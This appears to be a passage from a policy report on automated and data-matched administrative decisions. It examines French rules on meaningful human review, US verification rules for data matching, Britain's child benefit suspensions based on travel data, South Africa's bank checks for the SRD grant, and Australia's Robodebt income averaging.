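The Defender insists that human intervention must have a real influence on the result. An official who presses a "confirm" key without checking anything does not intervene. An official might intervene by doing the same task as the algorithm and, if the two results differ, deciding which one to use. The Constitutional Council accepted another form of intervention in December 2019, when it reviewed a scheme for collecting online content to detect tax fraud. Tax officials had to corroborate and add to the software's findings, which the Council regarded as an individual assessment. The French data protection authority takes a similar view of remote exams. Some monitoring software may only alert an invigilator to something odd, and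 a person must check before anybody confirms a suspicion of cheating.

### Whether anyone could read the university applications

French university admissions can be used to test whether individual review is feasible. From 2011, Admission post-bac allocated students fully automatically and attracted much criticism, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). Under its successor, Parcoursup, applicants register their choices on a national platform. An admissions board at each institution ranks the applications it receives, often with its own algorithm or a tool from the ministry. The platform then matches the rankings with the applicants' choices and sends out offers.

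In April 2020, the Constitutional Council ruled that universities may not base their decisions exclusively on an algorithm. The admissions board must assess the merits of each application, and then the head of the institution must do the same. The Council did not specify how thorough this assessment must be.

In 2018 Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and the board had about a month to review them. The following table assumes 21 working days of seven hours, or 147 hours per reader. It also assumes that readers do nothing else and that one person reads each file once.

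| Law degree, 2018 | Applications | Time per file, one reader | Time per file, ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne | 14,777 | 36 seconds | 6.0 minutes |
| Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas | 13,084 | 40 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| Paris Descartes | 9,841 | 54 seconds | 9.0 minutes |

These assumptions are generous to the universities, since lecturers also have to teach and mark exams. Ten readers at Paris 1 spending a third of their working time on applications would have two minutes for each file. The university could have spent a quarter of an hour on every application, but only with about 25 people working full-time for the month. The Defender does not blame the board members and describes their task as partly impossible.

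Senator Jacques Grosperrin said in 2019 that the algorithm at Paris Descartes had first ranked the applications. He said the board then looked at about 600 from candidates in the university's own catchment area and the first 100 from elsewhere. If he was describing the law degree and those figures are complete, the board looked at about 7 per cent of the applications.

Reading from the top of a ranking saves the most time, but it doesn't protect against an error like the one in Affelnet. A file with a false zero falls to the bottom of the ranking, which nobody reads, so the worse the error, the less likely the board is to see it. To find such errors, a board would also have to read some low-ranked files, particularly those with rare values.

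The Defender had earlier reached a milder conclusion about Parcoursup. Complainants feared that universities had sorted thousands of applications automatically, sometimes without examining them individually. The investigation that led to the Défenseur des droits' *Décision n° 2019-021* (2019) found no fully automated procedures at the institutions, according to AEF's *Le secret des délibérations du jury ne doit pas s'opposer à l'information* (2019). The two positions are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the procedure from the individual decision. If a board reads 700 files, the procedure is not fully automated, but the decision about an applicant whose file it never opened may well be.

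Universities can also use human judgment when they design the formula. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a political science institute, wrote its own algorithm, which compares an applicant's marks with the class average. It favours students with grants and applicants from schools in the Cordées de la Réussite, a scheme to widen access to higher education. In 2023, pupils from that scheme made up 19 per cent of eligible applicants under the institute's algorithm, compared with 3 per cent under the ministry's tool. Students with grants made up 12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. Vincent Tiberj, who designed the algorithm, calls this a sociological choice.

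But choosing a formula doesn't involve examining anyone's file. The Defender points out that the Bordeaux method works against applicants from classes where everyone performs at a similar level. An excellent pupil in a uniformly excellent class looks average, for much the same reason that Ofqual's algorithm could undervalue a gifted pupil at a weak school. Someone would have to know the class and have time to think about it to notice this, and 36 seconds would hardly be enough.

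Thirty-six seconds would be enough to notice 0.000 in the column for school assessments. A program can also find such values automatically and refer every file that contains one to an official before a decision is made. The volume of cases may explain why officials don't weigh the merits of every applicant, but it is a poor excuse for missing a manifest error.

### Maxwell's conditions for a real intervention

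The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, warned in 2014 that officials might almost always follow systems that authorities presented as decision support, making human involvement only apparent. It proposed a non-binding instrument with criteria for judging whether human intervention is effective. Ten years later, the Defender found that nobody had implemented the proposal.

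The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that the person who intervenes must have the authority to change the result and the competence to review it. The Defender understands competence to include practical means as well as intellectual ability, so an expert without access to the file would not qualify.

The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, whose work the Defender summarises, adds two conditions. The reviewer must know how the algorithm works and what its limits are, including which rules its designers used and when. The reviewer must also deliberate, by thinking critically about the result in its context and asking whether the case is atypical.

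In the Affelnet case, the regional director had the necessary authority, because the Education Code gives the director the power to assign places. Competence would have been easy to secure, since the Defender notes that an official could have checked the zero against the pupil's school marks. Knowledge of the system's limits would have meant knowing that 0.000 might stand for missing marks. The procedure failed most clearly on deliberation, because the zero marked the pupil out as atypical and there is no sign that anyone considered it. Under Maxwell's conditions, the decision was therefore fully automated, regardless of the Education Code's provisions on a committee.

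Maxwell also explains why officials with the necessary powers may still not use them. If an official has to justify rejecting a recommendation to a manager but can accept one without explanation, accepting it is safer. The British visa officers who needed a senior colleague's agreement to approve a "red" application faced this kind of pressure. The pressure adds to automation bias, and an authority can reduce it by asking officials for reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

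Maxwell also proposes that the authority define separate tasks for the official and the computer before it introduces the system, and that it test whether the official's intervention is effective. Students at ENA, then France's national school of administration, suggested that authorities also specify when the official intervenes, whether the task is to verify the result or to exercise discretion, and what information the official considers besides the result. An authority could apply this to Affelnet by instructing officials to compare every zero with the pupil's school record before the first round.

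Without such preparation, the official may serve mainly as somebody to blame. A Council of Europe study from 2019 describes people in this position as "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take responsibility for a system they only partly control.

### Huttner's alternative

The legal scholar Liane Huttner proposes to look at the algorithm's result instead of the official. Under her test, a result is directly applicable if it supplies the whole substance of the decision. It must be clear enough that nobody has to interpret it, precise enough to apply to the situation in question, and complete enough to leave no room for discretion. If an authority uses such a result, the rules on fully automated decisions apply. Huttner classifies each use of an algorithm separately, so the same program can decide one case and support an official in another.

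In the Affelnet case, the software produced a refusal for a named pupil at each lycée she had chosen. That result was clear and precise, and it was also complete if the director simply adopted it, as the Defender's findings suggest. Huttner's test would therefore almost certainly classify the decision as fully automated. On this approach, the director's unused power to change any allocation does not turn a finished result into a suggestion, though the authority could cite that power as an objection. If a committee really examined another pupil's circumstances, for example because the pupil was returning to education, the same software might count as decision support in that case.

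Both tests lead to the same classification but need different evidence. Applying Maxwell's conditions requires finding out what the officials did, and the authority holds most of that information. The Defender's decision dates from 26 June 2023, two years after the allocation. Under Huttner's test, the parents could have relied largely on the sheet of points and the refusals.

However, Huttner's test would only have brought the decision under the rules for full automation. Those rules make a decision invalid if it lacks a notice about the algorithm, but they do not require anyone to look at the file beforehand, so the test would not have prevented the error. An official who met Maxwell's conditions before the decision would have asked about the zero and spared the girl the refusals. Maxwell's conditions are therefore better for designing a review, but Huttner's test is better for classifying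 a decision when an authority cannot show that a review took place.

Huttner's approach may also miss a risk score that officials nearly always follow. A score does not specify the outcome, so it is hardly a complete decision, although it could still count as a decision under the SCHUFA judgment. The French family allowance funds use risk scores to select recipients for inspection, and the Defender asks whether an automated step that plays such a decisive role should count as a decision.

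The other weakness is that a broader definition of full automation also extends French law's ban on fully automated decisions that use sensitive data. The Defender notes that many processing operations use health and disability data, particularly in the social sector. One local authority uses an algorithm to help set the amount of a disability benefit and describes the decision as partially automated. If the calculated amount counted as directly applicable under Huttner's test, the authority might have to stop using the program on its own, even where it works well.

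How often this would happen depends on what counts as sensitive data. According to the French data protection authority, the Conseil d'État tends not to treat the mere fact of a disability as health data if it reveals neither the type nor the extent of the disability. The EU's Court of Justice has tended to read "sensitive data" broadly, to include information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly.

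### What has become of the recommendations

The Defender combined these ideas in its 2024 recommendations. It mainly asked for mandatory criteria and procedures that define human intervention in partially automated decisions. Failing that, it asked that Huttner's test be considered. It also recommended that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issue clear guidelines on sensitive data, and it called for a review of whether the French ban on using such data still makes sense as a protection against discrimination.

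The Defender's later publications do not report that France has adopted binding criteria for human intervention. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the growing role of algorithms in administrative decisions and reports that the number of complaints remains low. The institution raised its recommendations again at several meetings with other public bodies, but the report's account of those meetings mentions the recommendations on transparency and information, not the criteria.

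The Défenseur des droits' *Bilan de mandat Claire Hédon* (2026), a review of the outgoing Defender's six years in office, gives examples of reforms she obtained from the government. Criteria for human intervention are not among them, but this is weak evidence that she did not obtain them, since the list is expressly incomplete. The review also records that, after members of parliament and a group of users complained about Arpège, faulty software that processed sick-leave payments, Hédon persuaded the national health insurance fund not to extend the trial nationwide.

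Her office can correct individual errors without any new criteria, as another case in the Défenseur des droits' annual report shows. A benefits office accused a mother of hiding a job at a hospital in another town and would not listen to her. One of the Defender's local representatives went through the documents, contacted the hospital and established that she had never worked there. The report does not attribute the accusation to an algorithm, but correcting it took a person who doubted the entry and checked it against another source, which the Affelnet file had lacked.

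## Payments stopped or refused on matched records in the United States, Britain and South Africa

Data matching compares records from two sources to find people who may not be entitled to a payment. A benefits agency might compare its list of recipients with bank accounts, payrolls or passenger lists. Even a correct comparison of accurate records can pick out the wrong people, because the bank or airline collected its data for another purpose and had no reason to record the facts that decide entitlement. Since 1988, US federal law has required agencies to verify many such matches before acting on them. Authorities in Britain and South Africa have recently stopped or refused payments without verifying the matches first.

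### Verification, notice and time to reply

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act of 1974, the main federal law on government records about individuals. Its central provision is section 552a(p) of title 5 of the United States Code, which GovInfo, the federal government's publishing service, reproduces. An agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally deny a payment under a federal benefit programme because of a match, or take any other adverse action against the person, until it has met three conditions:

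1. The agency has independently verified the information.
2. It has sent the person a notice that states its findings and explains that she can contest them.
3. The time for her reply has run out. If the programme's own rules set no period, she has 30 days from the notice.

Verification means that the agency investigates and confirms the specific information it wants to act on. If the match concerns money, the agency must, where applicable, confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when they had it. Australia's practice of spreading a year's income evenly over fortnights would probably not have met the requirement to confirm when the person had the money.

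Suppose a disabled man receives a benefit open only to people with less than 2,000 dollars in savings. A match with bank records turns up an account in his name holding 6,000 dollars. The money belongs to his mother, who added him to the account so he could pay her bills if she fell ill. A call to the bank would confirm the balance but might not reveal whose money it is, so the agency would have to ask the man or his mother. In this respect the American rule demands more than the German provision on ignored facts, which obliges an authority to consider what a person tells it. An American agency must look for the fact itself before acting on a match.

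The Social Security Administration (1997), which runs the federal pension and disability schemes, applied the rule by instructing its staff to independently verify all data from a match and give the recipient advance notice before taking any adverse action.

The Act allows two exceptions. Each agency that takes part in matching has an internal Data Integrity Board to oversee it. The board can waive verification if the information covers only a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid her under a federal programme, and if there is a high degree of confidence that it is accurate. This makes sense when an agency reports its own payments, since the payer is the best source for the amount. The person still receives a notice. An agency may also act before the notice period ends if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

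The Act's definition of a matching programme excludes many comparisons. These include statistical and research projects, matches of tax information for tax administration, certain matches that identify prisoners, and evidence-gathering by criminal law enforcement agencies against named suspects. Congress later exempted anti-fraud matches by the Department of Health and Human Services and by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. A benefit that a state or city funds and runs alone is not a federal benefit programme. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, because it uses the definition of an individual in the Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974*.

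People the Act does not cover may have other protection. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), for example, the Supreme Court required a hearing before an authority cuts off welfare payments. The Act's scope is uncertain even within the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies interpreted the scope differently. The auditors attributed this partly to unclear guidance from the White House budget office.

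### British families who appeared to have emigrated

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. In 2026-27 the benefit is worth £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants must normally live in the UK, and payments end after eight weeks of living abroad, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. HMRC relies on families to report a move. After a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the parents until the child is 16.

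HMRC used travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find families who had left the UK without reporting it. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the limits of these data. They consist mainly of passenger details that carriers submit before departure, so they include people who cancelled or missed the journey. The UK collects no border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold its data on people arriving. HMRC also began with flights only, so a family that flew to France and took the ferry home appeared to have stayed in France. The Home Office advised HMRC that the data could not establish residence on their own.

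HMRC took that advice in its 2024 pilot. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It removed 79 for reasons such as a posting abroad in government service. Experienced staff then looked for the others in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax from wages, and removed 527 who evidently still had a job in the UK. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 while it asked them for proof of residence, and it judged 61 per cent of them ineligible.

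When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. It had planned to use staff with compliance experience, but they were not available in time, so it employed temporary staff instead. Reading PAYE records takes some judgment, because an occupational pension or a job with an international employer does not prove that somebody lives in Britain, and HMRC thought this too difficult for newcomers. Operational, analytical and policy staff decided to move the check at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks.

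Two other changes made matters worse. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC also sent an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area.

By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One mother had not boarded her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Another had missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The scheme also affected parents whose child was born after the supposed absence, although HMRC could have compared the dates itself.

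HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making and that its staff had suspended each payment manually, following guidance. This may well be accurate, but it shows how little a manual step can achieve. The staff knew that a travel record suggested a long absence, but HMRC had removed the check most likely to contradict it. Under Maxwell's conditions for a real intervention, they had the authority to act but hardly any means of reviewing the result. A law that only required an official to take part would probably have permitted these suspensions, but the American rule would not have, because nobody had verified the absence or given the parents time to reply.

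From the end of October HMRC stopped opening new cases and trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the PAYE check. By mid-November it had reinstated 5,327 payments as a result, 22 per cent of those it had suspended. HMRC had held the evidence for these families all along. The simpler check was less rigorous than the original and favoured the claimant, so HMRC may have reinstated payments to some people who had left the country. But if temporary staff could learn the check within weeks, staffing was a weak reason for having none at the start. Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, called dropping the PAYE check a "costly error", the BBC reported.

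### How many of the families were entitled

Payments had resumed for 17,048 claimants by the end of December 2025, according to HMRC figures reported in PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). In January 2026 several news outlets instead reported that 17,048 of the 23,794 families had been entitled to their money. Polish Express, citing the Guardian, added that just over 1,100 had not been entitled and that more than 5,500 cases were unresolved.

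John-Paul Marks (2026), the head of HMRC, gave the Treasury Committee later totals in a letter of 2 September. His rounded figures show how the picture changed:

| | October 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed eligible | 2,500 | 12,800 | 13,700 | 14,400 |
| Found ineligible | 600 | 1,000 | 9,600 | 9,300 |
| Still open | 20,800 | 10,000 | 500 | 100 |
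| Ineligible share of closed cases | 19% | 8% | 41% | 39% |

About six in ten matches were finally found to be wrong, compared with more than nine in ten among the cases closed as of December. Entitled families had good reason to send their proof quickly, while HMRC closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February. If the figures cover the same claimants, at least 2,500 of the 17,048 resumed payments went to people whom HMRC later found ineligible.

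Even the July totals are an imperfect measure of who lived in Britain. HMRC let many claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably moved some ineligible people into the first row. Its procedure was also to end payments to people who did not reply, so the second row may include entitled parents. Some of these parents have since succeeded in a mandatory reconsideration, HMRC's internal appeal, which is partly why the number of ineligible claimants has fallen since February.

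The errors were concentrated where the travel data were weakest. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and confirmed 744 of them, or 90 per cent, as eligible. People there can fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border, which leaves no record of their return in the Home Office data.

HMRC defended immediate suspension partly by pointing to the high share of ineligible claims in its pilot, but waiting four more weeks would have cost little. At 2026-27 rates, Child Benefit for 9,300 ineligible families over that period would come to about £1.0 million if each had one child and £1.7 million if each had two. HMRC puts its gross savings from these cases at £60 million, and it could have tried to recover the extra payments. An entitled parent whose payments were suspended lost the money immediately and then had to find bank statements,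 travel documents and letters from the school and the doctor.

HMRC accepted much of this when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks PAYE first and gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence. Marks reported that by 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of those closed. The early results of the first rollout were far from the final ones, so it is too soon to tell how much the matching has improved.

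### South African deposits that counted as income

In Britain, HMRC already held evidence that would have cleared thousands of claimants, while the South African authorities lacked a fact that usually only the applicant could supply.

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency help during the pandemic. It pays 370 rand a month to adults aged 18 to 59 whose income or financial support is no more than 624 rand. They apply online to the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which compares their details with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and the population register. SASSA also asks commercial banks how much money has entered applicants' accounts. The banks do these checks under contracts with SASSA and the Department of Social Development, according to May (2026) in *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system*. If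 the bank check and the databases conflict, the bank check prevails.

Writing in Daily Maverick, two lawyers from the centre that represented a friend of the court in the later appeal described a typical case. An unemployed woman collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral. If two of them deposit 400 rand each into her account, the total exceeds the limit, and SASSA refuses the grant even if she gives all 800 rand to the undertaker the next day. A deposit can also be a loan, a transfer within the household, a payout from a savings club or money for a neighbour who has no account. The bank correctly reports the deposit, but the amount does not show what the money was for.

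The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system in the High Court in Pretoria. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ruled for them on most points on 23 January 2025. A central question was what counts as income or financial support, because under the regulations a person who receives neither has insufficient means. He held that income is money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that financial support is other regular money to which the recipient has a legal right. Funeral contributions and one-off loans are neither. On this reading, SASSA applied the wrong legal test whenever it treated such a deposit as income.

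Judge Twala noted that the bank check could not take account of why money had arrived, and that some applicants shared an account with relatives. SASSA itself had called the check a "blunt instrument" in its reports. Both sides accepted that the government databases used for the other check were unreliable, since people stayed on them long after they had lost a job or finished a course. The government had argued that applicants should keep their entries up to date, which Twala called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He declared both checks unconstitutional and invalid, along with the rule that people could apply only online.

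He also found that the state had kept these checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. This finding is easier to dispute than the others. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect, but those regulations also lowered the income limit from 595 to 350 rand. Whatever the state's motive, the bank check is defective because it is meant to test income but cannot identify it.

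The state defended the bank check mainly by pointing to the size of the programme. The National Treasury argued that public money needs safeguards against fraud and that no other method could prove individual income as reliably. It said that the grant would in effect become universal without the check, and that it could cost up to 60 billion rand more a year if large gifts and loans did not count as income. Twala accepted that a programme of this size is open to abuse, but not that the state could address that risk by excluding people who qualified.

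The argument that there are too many cases for officials to review has some force. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million, which leaves 5.7 million. At five minutes each, reviewing these cases would take 475,000 hours a month, or about 3,200 full-time staff at 147 hours each. But SASSA could first message applicants to ask what a specific deposit was for, and have staff read only the answers that might change the result. The online form already asks how much money the applicant received in the past month, including gifts. Twala saw nothing wrong with that question, though the answer helps little unless SASSA then separates gifts from income.

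### An appeal that could not hear the explanation

A refused applicant could appeal to a tribunal within 90 days, but regulation 6(c) barred applicants from submitting any evidence or information that they had not given SASSA when they applied. Nobody had told the woman with the funeral money that the deposit would count against her, so she had no reason to explain it when she applied, and the regulation stopped her from explaining it on appeal.

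The state conceded in the High Court that the procedure was too narrow and that a proper appeal would allow new evidence and a fresh decision. The Treasury argued that such an appeal would correct wrongful exclusions. Twala struck the word "not" out of the regulation, so that applicants may submit new information. He did not accept that this fixed the problems with the earlier checks, partly because of the delay between an application and the outcome of an appeal.

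The judge later gave the state leave to appeal because the case was complex and serious, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. In South Africa an appeal ordinarily suspends the judgment being appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard on 25 August 2026 that SASSA still checks accounts every month, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*.

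At that hearing Jason Brickhill, for the two organisations, told the court that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99 per cent fail, which he called a massive red flag (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The refusal rate alone does not show whether the first decisions were right. Most appeals might be unfounded, but a tribunal that consults the same records and hears no new facts will usually reach the same result anyway. Brickhill also cited estimates that database errors wrongly exclude up to 33 per cent of applicants. The High Court had a similar figure of 35 per cent, which came from a 2021 report and was based on unemployment data one to two years out of date. These are estimates of the errors that old data would cause, and nobody had counted individual mistakes.

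Herman van Eeden, for SASSA and the department, answered that the agency tells applicants why it has refused them. They can then correct the entry in the relevant database, and the tribunal checks it again. This could help somebody whom the unemployment insurance fund still lists by mistake, but not the woman with the funeral money, because the bank's record of her deposit is accurate.

According to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026), Van Eeden also argued that free call centres provide human intervention and that kiosks help people without a suitable phone. Brickhill replied that the kiosks were a pilot in only some offices. Neither measure is a review of the bank check unless the staff involved can set aside its result.

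The Global Center on AI Governance, the friend of the court, argued that a person refused money they need to survive is owed individual reasons they can understand. Much of the argument, though, was about whether courts may tell the government to raise the grant and the income limit. According to allAfrica, the Treasury estimated that the wider relief would cost 93 to 139 billion rand a year, while Roberts gives the upper figure as 109 billion. The court reserved judgment. It could decide in the state's favour on the grant and income limit and still uphold the ruling on the checks.

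### What an American agency would have had to ask

The American Act does not apply in either country. If its conditions for verification had applied, they would have covered most of the missing facts:

| Person | Missing fact | Who held it | Duty to find out under the American rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| British parent with a job | Continuing work in the UK | HMRC | Yes, from its own records |
| British parent who never boarded | The cancelled journey | The parent, perhaps the airline | Yes |
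| Family that returned by ferry or through Dublin | The return journey | The family, perhaps the carrier | Yes |
| British parent of a child born after the absence | That the absence came before the birth | HMRC | Yes, from its own records |
| South African holding funeral money | Whose money it was | The applicant and her relatives | Yes, because of the "own use" test |
| South African on an outdated database | When the job or course ended | The applicant, her employer or college | Yes |
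| South African with a loan | That she had to repay it | The applicant and the lender | Doubtful |

The loan is the hard case because the borrower does have access to the money for her own use. An agency could confirm the amount, the access and the dates and still refuse her, since whether a loan counts as income depends on the programme's rules. The American verification rule might not protect her, though Twala's definition would. For the funeral money, a correct definition of income helps only if somebody finds out what the deposit was.

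The American rule also requires more of the agency than HMRC's new procedure does when a claimant fails to reply. HMRC suspends the benefit if a claimant does not answer its first letter within a month. Under the 1988 Act, an unanswered letter satisfies the conditions on notice and time, but the agency must still have verified the information. If HMRC were bound by that rule, a mother who spent the month in intensive care would keep her payments unless HMRC had confirmed from another source that she had left the country. An American agency might argue that it was acting on the claimant's failure to cooperate rather than on the match, which would weaken the protection considerably.

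American law would have made it harder for HMRC to drop the PAYE check. Federal agencies must set out their verification procedures in a written matching agreement, and an agency must not supply data if it has reason to believe that the recipient is not verifying matches. In Britain, a cross-government board had approved the data sharing after the pilot, but HMRC did not have to tell the board or the Home Office about later changes to its process. It did not tell the board about changes it was already planning. The board has since introduced an annual check in which authorities must declare such changes.

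The closest American counterpart to Child Benefit is arguably the child tax credit. The tax authority administers it, so a comparable match might well count as tax administration, which the Act exempts from its verification rule. The Act would also leave out many of the foreign nationals whom the other two schemes cover. Some people with only temporary residence rights can claim Child Benefit in Britain, and a South African court opened the distress grant to asylum seekers in June 2020. In the United States, people in either group would fall outside the Act's definition of an individual unless they had permanent residence.

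## Averaged income and automatic payment cancellations in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used data matching to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people, without the American check on when each person had the money. The scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, used a simple formula and no machine learning. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on it in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints much of the report's overview.

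### How averaging created debts

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the department. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker over a longer period, and had to give only the financial year for that period, not exact dates.

The department used Robodebt to compare the two records and asked recipients to explain any discrepancy online. If a recipient did not respond, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period. It recorded an overpayment for every fortnight in which the average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, and it recovered debts from current benefits and tax refunds or through debt collectors.

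In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year. She then loses her job, draws benefit for the remaining 13 and truthfully reports no income. Recipients in this example can earn $100 a fortnight with no reduction and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

| Fortnights | Actual pay | Averaged pay | True overpayment | Overpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
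| 1 to 13, working, no benefit | $2,000 | $1,000 | None | None |
| 14 to 26, no work, on benefit | $0 | $1,000 | None | $450 each |
| Whole year | $26,000 | $26,000 | None | $5,850 |

The program takes the $1,000 average, subtracts $100 and halves the remaining $900, which gives $450 for every fortnight on benefit. With the penalty, the department would demand $6,435 from someone who owes nothing.

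An official with her payslips would see the mistake at once, because they show 13 payments of $2,000, the last just before her benefit began. Even without the payslips, the date of her benefit claim would give an official reason to ask whether she had worked all year.

Even a careful official cannot answer that question from the annual total. Suppose another woman earned $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, received benefit in the last 13 and hid her pay. Her employer would also report $26,000, but this woman would owe $5,850. Averaging can also hide a debt. Someone who earns $1,000 in a single fortnight on benefit and doesn't report it owes $450, but averaged over the year, that pay comes to about $38 a fortnight, which is below the threshold.

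Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many benefit recipients do not have steady pay. An expert who wrote a report for the Commission singled out students in The Conversation, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. Robodebt therefore had two of the faults described at the start. Its rule departed from the law, and it ignored when people had earned their money.

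### What officials had checked before

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but a discrepancy used to be only the start of an inquiry. Officials selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it reflected their actual earnings.

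For the financial years 2010-11 to 2012-13, the government planned 866,857 reviews, about 14 times as many as officials would have done at the old rate. It expected Robodebt and some related measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, and most of that depended on keeping officials out of the process. The Commission found the reasoning behind this faulty. A discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officials had probably already found most of the money in the 20,000 files they examined for each year.

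Putting an official back into the process would not have been enough to protect people. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff did the work by hand, but they too relied on the employer's total if nobody replied. Dividing $26,000 by 26 fortnights gives the same result whether an official or a program does it. The old reviews protected people because officers had to look for better evidence before they claimed a debt.

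### Leaving the proof to recipients

Robodebt shifted the search for pay records to recipients, who were much worse placed to do it. Unlike compliance officers, recipients could not compel employers to hand over the records. The reviews went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had claimed benefits.

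Many people did not know they had anything to prove. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, but former recipients had often moved or stopped checking their online accounts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. The department also left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Replying could also create a debt. If asked to confirm that her employer had paid her $26,000, the woman in the example would truthfully say yes, and the program would then average the amount. Nobody warned recipients of this. The policy scholar Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, describes a long page of legal text on which clicking "Next" counted as admitting the overpayment. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404.

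Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her debt only after the department seized her tax refund. The department had claimed $2,754 and sent its letters to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. When she went to court, the government recalculated the debt as $1.48, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

Staff could not always override automated processes, even when they knew something was wrong. An inquiry report extracted by barnoldlaw (2022) includes an example from a welfare rights service about a woman with a brain injury. Her debt recovery should have paused while a tribunal reviewed her case, and the agency had noted this on her record.

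### The government's concession in court

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

External reviews did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the program's business rules, the written specification of what it should do, and accepted that they reflected the law. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because averaging could not prove what anyone had earned. The department recalculated those debts on other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients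 could hardly rely on them.

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over exactly the same period. The government then conceded Amato's case. The Canberra Times reported that Justice Davies made consent orders in November stating that a decision-maker could not have been satisfied that Amato owed the alleged amount. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful.

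In 2020 the government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. To settle a class action, it also paid $112 million, including legal costs, as interest to some of those affected and agreed to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

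Lawyers Weekly reported that the Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence and that the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, dealt with the approval on 23 June 2026. The headnote of his judgment includes the phrase "fiasco in public administration".

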